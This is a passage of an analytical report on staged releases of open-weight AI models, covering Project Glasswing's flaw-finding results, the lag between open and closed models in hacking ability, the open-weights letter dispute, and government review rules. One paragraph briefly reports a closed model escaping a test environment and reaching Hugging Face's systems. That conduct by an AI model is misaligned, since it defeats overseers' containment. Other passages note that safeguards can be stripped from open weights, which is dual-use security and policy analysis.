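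- an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of that last group and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. So most of the model's reports were sound, but it overstated the severity of many bugs.

Fixing the flaws took much longer. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, with 629 known patches, or 12%, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second includes less serious flaws and many recent reports. Still, maintainers were not catching up, and some had asked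 Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records after almost five months. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws in one sample high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity objected to the bookkeeping but still thought AI tools were very useful for finding flaws.

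The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and the head start was smaller than it looked. Anthropic conceded in its May update that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos Preview finds subtler ones and is better at turning them into attacks. UK AISI's tests support the claim about attacks, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

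Anthropic's counts also give a rough idea of how much a wait can achieve. Between Garrity's check, around the start of September, and November 2, the number of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629. That is about 208 in two months, or between three and four a day. At that rate maintainers would fix about 40 flaws in the twelve days for which Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about 415 in four months. On November 2 they had 4,458 reported flaws still to fix:

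| Length of wait | Flaws fixed | Share of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | about 40 | 1% |
| 4 months | about 415 | 9% |

Maintainers probably fix the worst flaws first, so the share of harm prevented could be larger than the share of flaws fixed. Even so, 1% is far below the 7.5% of harm that preparation had to prevent for a wait to be worthwhile in the earlier worked example. Anthropic also found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is longer than Moonshot's or Reflection's whole wait.

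Companies that fix their own code move faster than open-source projects, which depend on volunteers to receive a report, check it and write the patch. In the spring, Anthropic released a tool that scans a company's software with public Claude models and suggests fixes, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start is therefore most useful to companies such as browser makers and cloud providers, which control their code and can send out updates themselves.

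Even a fast company takes time to get a fix to users after writing it. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before the update goes out. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about two months, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Because attackers with a capable open model can use these fixes as a guide, the head start that staging gives defenders has to be long enough for them to both write the fixes and install them.

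In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Approved users face fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. This is closer to a permanent arrangement for defenders than to a head start, and Anthropic can continue it because it hasn't published the weights.

### Eleven days against four months

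Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a company with access to the leading closed model can use it for months before anyone can download an equally good one. UK AISI calls this lag "preparation time". It already gives defenders a longer head start than any hosted trial has.

UK AISI measured the lag in hacking ability by giving each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. UK AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. It did the same with its simulated networks, averaging ten runs per model.

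On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the longest network attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer networks than tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks, but on the network it did worse than a Claude model that was already seven months old and had never been the best at hacking. The lag of four to seven months therefore describes the leading open model better than open models in general.

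UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It didn't tune the open models for the tests, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they were. It also warned that the result can't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways:

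| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on December 3 |

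Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which it found the best open models eight points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at about three months, so by this measure the gap had widened a little, while UK AISI saw it narrow in hacking. The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which beat GLM-5.3 on every hacking test that Moonshot reported.

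*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score to the day an open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. The 93-day figure adds the 29 days that passed before Raschka made the comparison, so it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The 64-day figure is the fair one to compare with other models at release, when Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

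These figures include Moonshot's waits, because Raschka uses the date the weights came out. Without the trials, K3 would have been 84 days behind and K3.1 Pro 52. The eleven-day wait made up 12% of K3's lag, and the twelve-day wait made up 19% of K3.1 Pro's. The rest of each lag came from Moonshot reaching the score later than the closed labs did.

The true lag could be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. The lag is also longer for anyone without a large computer. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the leader of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted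 on one chip scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size trailed by three points. An attacker can rent a larger model from a hosting company, but that company can then see the requests.

The lag between the leading closed models and open-weight models protects people for much longer than a single lab's delay, about ten times as long if the lag is four months and the delay is twelve days. But no lab chose the length of the lag, and nobody can promise that it will last, because an open-weight lab that took the lead would end it with one release. The lag also helps only defenders who have access to the leading closed models and act on what they find.

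The head start that staging gives defenders may be shorter than they need. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. On UK AISI's figures, an open-weight equivalent could have arrived between early August and early November. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, close to the 76% average that UK AISI and CAISI had reported in July for the strongest closed models. Moonshot may have run the test differently, so the match is only suggestive. If it holds, the head start on building exploits lasted a few months, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched when it ended.

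Each day that the leading open-weight lab delays a release adds a day to the lag, provided no other lab publishes an equal model in the meantime. If Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro back for 90 days, the software industry's usual period for keeping a flaw private, the lag at release would have been 142 days. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, scored slightly higher on Moonshot's main hacking test. A delay by a lab that trails the best open model adds nothing to the lag.

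### The letter and the reply

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026. On July 22, while K3's weights were still private, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed labs gain from extra scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought this could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Some US officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

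Two days later a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Reflection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios had described OpenAI as an opponent of open models. Anthropic did not sign.

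Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that many people run models on, and hosting companies need weights to host. SpaceX signed although its AI division had still not published Grok 3. But eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners also signed, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software. These partners had been able to use the restricted model for defence since April and still wanted open models.

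The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them or easily trace modified versions. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that many teams examining a model will find more problems than its developer would alone. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

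Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because the ban would not apply to criminals or hostile governments. He proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping the large-scale copying of American models through distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

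Both documents reject a ban and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful distillation, but they differ over what a developer has to show before it publishes. Under the letter's approach, protections come after harm has happened. Amodei wants evidence before publication, because a developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

#### Do open models help defenders more?

The letter's best argument is that defenders need strong models they control. The June shutdown supports this, though the letter doesn't mention the shutdown. A security team that relied on Fable 5 lost it for about two weeks by government order, while a team running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. The filters on closed models also hinder security work, so Anthropic needed a programme to lift them for approved professionals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according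 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

A critic quoted in the same article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Glasswing's results support this criticism for open-source software. Maintainers had enough reports but too little time to write patches, so giving more people a tool that finds flaws would lengthen the queue of unpatched flaws, and an attacker needs only one. The letter's argument is stronger for companies that repair their own code, since wide access let them patch thousands of flaws in weeks, although they used a hosted model.

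The letter's weakest part is the phrase about demonstrated harms. Waiting for proof works when a company can withdraw a product, but the signatories had already accepted that nobody can withdraw open weights. By the time someone demonstrates the harm, the only remedy left is to defend against it.

#### Would testing treat open and closed models alike?

Amodei's strongest argument concerns biology, which the letter doesn't discuss. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, a four-month lag would hardly help, and neither would a hosted trial of any plausible length. Only withholding the weights, or removing the ability from the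 model, would make a difference.

The argument depends on a model reaching that level, and published tests of open-weight models haven't shown one that does. OpenAI found no large advance with gpt-oss even after training it for biology, though that was in 2025. Amodei reasonably treats the matter as an open question that testing should settle. But as Che and colleagues showed, testing establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a fail.

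The proposal would also be less even-handed in practice than it sounds. Suppose testing showed that a model could help make a weapon once its refusals were removed. A closed lab could add filters, monitor its users and probably still sell the model. An open-weight lab couldn't do this, because anyone could remove the filters, so the same result would block its release. The unequal effect comes from a difference in how much control the labs keep over their models, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic's motive is commercial, but Anthropic sells only hosted access and would benefit.

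Some evidence counts against the charge of self-interest. The exemption for smaller developers would place most of the burden on leading labs, including Anthropic. The Decoder noted that Amodei had issued similar warnings about his own company's models, and that these had helped lead to the US order against those models. He also rejected the ban that would have protected Anthropic from its cheapest competitors.

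In his reply, he doesn't say how capable a model must be to count as "sufficiently capable" or what should happen to one that fails testing, which are the points that matter most to a lab deciding whether to publish. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a rule that covered only American labs would barely change the lag between open and closed models.

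### Hosted fine-tuning as a middle course

Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model that stays on the developer's servers, falls between ordinary hosted access and open weights. Much of the appeal of open weights for most businesses is that they can adapt a model to their own work. A hosted service lets them do that without finding the chips to run a large model.

Under closed access, the developer keeps most of the controls in the comparison. It could let security firms train a model to find flaws and still stop a customer who trained one to carry out attacks.

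The open letter lists what companies want from open weights, and hosted fine-tuning supplies only part of it:

| What a customer may want | Hosted fine-tuning | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the model to its own work | Yes, by the methods the developer offers | Yes, by any method |
| Keep its data on its own computers | No | Yes |
| Choose a cheaper host | No | Yes |
| Keep the model if the developer retires it or loses permission to offer it | No | Yes |
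| Examine the model's internal workings | No | Yes |

The last row matters most to researchers. A hosted service normally lets them retrain a model but not alter its internal calculations. Retraining alone, however, recovered much of the hidden knowledge in Che and colleagues' experiments.

Customers of a hosted service also put work into a model they can't take with them. The letter argues that companies should own the value they create, including specialised versions of a model. These customers own their examples but not the model trained on them, so if the developer raises its prices, they have to pay or start again elsewhere. This is a smaller problem when the developer has promised to publish the weights, as Thinking Machines had with Inkling 2 Small, because customers can expect to take their versions away later. The hosted service is then a stage of the release in which customers can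 start their own training early.

Hosted fine-tuning makes most sense as a permanent policy when the model is clearly ahead of anything people can download. Customers accept the restrictions because they can't get the same ability elsewhere, and the developer's controls protect against risks that downloadable models don't already pose. Once an open-weight model catches up, which takes a few months by the measurements above, customers can download it and train it freely. The restrictions then protect against very little, and the developer has to compete on price and convenience.

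## Do governments require a wait before weights are published?

Governments have mostly left the length of the wait to the labs. As of early December 2026, the United States runs a voluntary review that can last up to 30 days, but it doesn't cover open-weight models. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, but sets no fixed waiting period. China has proposed export controls on AI technologies linked to hacking. These controls could delay publication if posting weights online counts as an export.

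### The American review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a review with three steps:

1. A developer asks whether its unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
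2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

The partners would receive the model after the 30 days, so the public would wait longer. If the partners then had it for another 30 days, the public would wait 60 days in total, about five times as long as Moonshot's wait. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

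Developers can decline to take part. The order rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Even so, the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

The review has already affected closed models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the rules. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. Anthropic, for example, shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a government order.

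The order doesn't mention open weights. Under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had recommended setting criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. Trump's officials built a testing process, but for closed models.

### Why the review leaves out open models

On August 4 officials showed the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not publish it, so the public knows its terms only from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.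 The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it is to be read as restricting them after release.

Officials have not publicly explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. People can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so reviewing the safeguards would achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

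The first reason is weaker than the second. A review of hacking ability doesn't depend on safeguards, since testers can measure what a model does with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The government would learn how much harm anyone could do with an open model, which is the most useful fact about it, while the developer could still withhold the weights.

Lobbying probably mattered too. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes that a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association won open models an exemption from safety checks. The campaign also opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which some officials had been considering. MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the exemption went too far. He would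 require reviews of both open and closed models and ban those that fail.

MacCarthy answers the point about removable safeguards by noting that people can also strip them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is limited because the company hosting a closed model can cut off a customer who does this. His argument about enforcement is more persuasive. Most people get open weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud servers, and American law can reach both. A ban wouldn't stop a determined criminal from finding a copy, but it would make a dangerous model much harder for most people to get.

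The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* points out that the summer's worst incidents involved closed models, including OpenAI's, which escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The article argues that such failures call for better containment by the developers concerned and don't justify making every downloadable model wait for federal review. This is a fair objection to reviewing every model, but MacCarthy's case concerns the most capable ones, and few open models would qualify.

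### A line that staged release blurs

The framework sorts models into open and closed, but a model in a hosted trial is closed at launch and open a week or two later. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 was a closed model whose weights Meta had promised to publish, without giving a date. MacCarthy thought it made no sense for that model to get less scrutiny than its closed predecessor just because Meta planned to publish the weights.

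If officials go by a model's status at launch, the exemption would discourage staging. An American lab could face a 30-day review if it first offered a frontier model on its own servers, but would face none if it published the weights on the first day. If officials go by the lab's stated plans, a lab could avoid the review by promising weights it never delivers, and xAI's record with Grok 3 shows how long such a promise can go unfulfilled. Neither problem has come up publicly, perhaps because no American open-weight model has yet reached the frontier.

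The exemption also has drawbacks for open-weight labs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

### What has changed since August

At the August 4 meeting, officials told companies they were considering adding the exempt open-weight models to the review, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, an article for The Daily Signal. By August 12, officials expected to extend the review to open models that reached the frontier, according to press reports.

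There is no public record that they have done so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, so officials could have changed it without outsiders knowing.

The next government measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

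- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of the four is about publishing weights, though Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google all publish some open-weight models. The first is hard to apply to those models because a developer can't monitor copies that other people run.

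The accord could still affect a release indirectly. An outside auditor might report that a company's controls had failed on a model it was about to publish, and the board committee would then have to get the problem fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or test method, so how often this would happen depends on whom each company hires. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had until the end of the month to hire auditors and until January 31, 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls.

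Congress seems more interested in speeding up open releases than in delaying them. In November, two House committees published a report on American companies' reliance on Chinese models. According to Uren (2026), in the Lawfare article *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, one of the report's main recommendations is to support an American open-weight industry. Some 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. Uren found the report vague about the specific security risks of those models.

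### Kimi K3: a threat and an unchanged date

In July 2026 the United States put public pressure on Moonshot, which was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. On July 22, five days before the planned release, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused the company of using a covert platform to distil Anthropic's Fable model and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the administration threatened sanctions over what it called "industrial-scale" theft.

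That week, the Commerce Department also said it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips. Talks about adding Moonshot to the department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms, were only "preliminary", according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge but said the practice is common in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

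Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27 as planned. That is limited evidence about how much influence Washington has, because officials objected to how Moonshot had built K3 and had not publicly asked it to hold the weights back. Delaying them wouldn't have answered either charge. If anything, the threat of sanctions gave Moonshot a reason to publish quickly, since they might later have made it harder to use American sites such as Hugging Face.

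Z.ai's record suggests that being on the Entity List wouldn't have stopped the release either. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, which can slow the training of its next model, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing one it has already trained.

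American officials have more power over companies that host Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists options the administration has considered, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a Commerce Department programme that could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department used it in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars.

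A hosting ban would reduce a model's use without changing its release date. The article proposes publishing test results on Chinese models first, then using them to justify narrower restrictions. That plan depends on publishing the results quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Britain and the United States published their joint test of K3 before the lab released the weights, so a government can publish results during a hosted trial. It would still need legal authority to act on them, and the United States has none over a Chinese lab's decision to publish weights.

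### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since August 2025. It covers any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", including those that publish the weights.

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common estimate for the main stage of training is:

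Calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the best open models of its day. A model like Reflection's Beam, with 23 billion active parameters, would need about 72 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in initial training alone. Strong but efficient models can therefore fall outside the strictest rules, though later training also counts and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

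A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. Either usually happens during training, well before launch.

| Duty | Open-weight model without systemic risk | Open-weight model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
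| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Not required | Required |
| Reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Not required | Required |

The exemptions in the middle column also require a licence that allows free use, modification and sharing. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission ruled out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses or set limits by number of users. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement, so K3 would probably lose the exemptions even if it had no systemic risk. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence would qualify.

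The Act doesn't specify how to test a model or how safe it must be. A voluntary code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 covers much of this. Developers that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and to release a model only if it stays within that level. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. Refusal training that meets this standard for a hosted model may therefore fall short once the weights are public.

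Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later.

The code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them. This requirement doesn't apply to models weaker than one people can already download, which is a marginal-risk test much like the ones labs apply to themselves.

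For a staged release, the timing of these duties matters more than their content. A developer can put a model on the EU market through an app, an API or a download, so the duties begin when the public first gets hosted access. For Kimi K3, that was July 16, not July 27. The hosted trial doesn't count as a testing period under the law, because the developer should have finished its evaluation before the trial began. Publishing the weights later might require an updated report, particularly if the first one relied on filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

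Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though this would achieve little once the weights are public. The Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the code in 2025. A Chinese lab with little business in Europe has less to fear from a fine based on its turnover.

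### China's proposed export controls

China's AI rules have so far focused on services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering people in China a chatbot that could influence public opinion. This can delay the hosted part of a staged release. The measures don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they don't clearly apply to weights posted on a foreign website.

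In October 2026, the week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, the government proposed export controls on AI technologies that generate malware or search for software vulnerabilities. These proposals come closer to regulating the weights themselves, but whether they would cover published weights depends first on whether such technologies include general-purpose models with strong hacking skills or only tools built for hacking. K3.1 Pro could solve most of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test even after the company had removed its security training data, so a definition based on ability would include it, while one based on purpose might not.

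Countries also differ on what counts as an export. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers the transfer of controlled items out of the country and their supply by Chinese companies to foreign organisations or individuals. Publishing a file that anyone in the world can download would seem to count as both. American export law generally does not cover software and technology that a company has made public.

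If the controls did cover weights, a lab would need a licence before publishing them. Under China's 2024 rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, the commerce ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a licence. If the new controls followed those rules and a lab applied around the time it launched the hosted model, its trial could last nine weeks instead of eleven days.

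The proposals have not visibly affected publication so far. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights within about three weeks of the proposals. A government that has benefited from the worldwide spread of its companies' open models has reason to write the rules narrowly.

### Publishing on a schedule in return for antitrust protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes using government influence to make closed labs publish more. American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on safety and on preventing the distillation of their models. The institute would grant that protection only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. An independent evaluator would have to pass each model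 before its release.

It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that they can't plan around. Licences are another reason, since 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American models that size. Regular American releases would also let more hosting companies compete on price.

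The labs seem to want antitrust protection. A Just Security article reports that company lawyers often can't authorise researchers to contact their counterparts at other labs about security, because the law is unclear. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Deeper cooperation, such as an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, carries more legal risk.

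The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the labs' intellectual property. The institute believes that some models could meet all three conditions, but concedes that the range may be narrow. Labs hold back even their old models partly because they fear distillation, and a competitor would find it easier to build on published weights than to distill a model.

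Antitrust protection may also be too little to persuade the labs. It would have to be worth more to each lab than the income the lab gives up when other companies can sell its model, and the labs have found other ways to cooperate. The six signatories of the September accord have already agreed to meet regularly and set common safety standards.

The most serious problem is that the schedule can conflict with the evaluation. If a model fails the week before its release date, the lab either misses the date or publishes an unsafe model. If the lab could lose its antitrust protection by missing the date, both the lab and its evaluator would be under pressure to find that the model passed. Congress could avoid this by letting a lab whose model fails release a weaker one on schedule instead. The evaluators would also need to be financially independent of the lab, and the schedule would need to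 leave them time to test altered versions of the model.

### Which rules would change a date today

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on when a lab publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-release review | Operating, voluntary, closed models only | None for a model released openly; unclear for one in a hosted trial |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from the end of December | None directly; an auditor's findings could delay a release |
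| American sanctions on Chinese labs | Threatened against Moonshot; Z.ai is on the Entity List | None so far |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Could delay the first launch of a model with systemic risk |
| Chinese export controls on AI linked to hacking | Proposed | None yet; possibly weeks if they cover weights |
| Scheduled releases for antitrust protection | Proposed by a think tank | None |

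Of these measures, only the EU's legally requires an open-weight developer to do safety work before a release. A lab that already tests thoroughly before launch would lose little time to it. A lab that tests during the hosted trial, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling 2 Small, would have to do some of that testing earlier if its model had systemic risk. Labs outside the EU can avoid delaying hosted access elsewhere by launching in Europe later, but this doesn't work for public weights, because Europeans can download them on the same day as everyone else.
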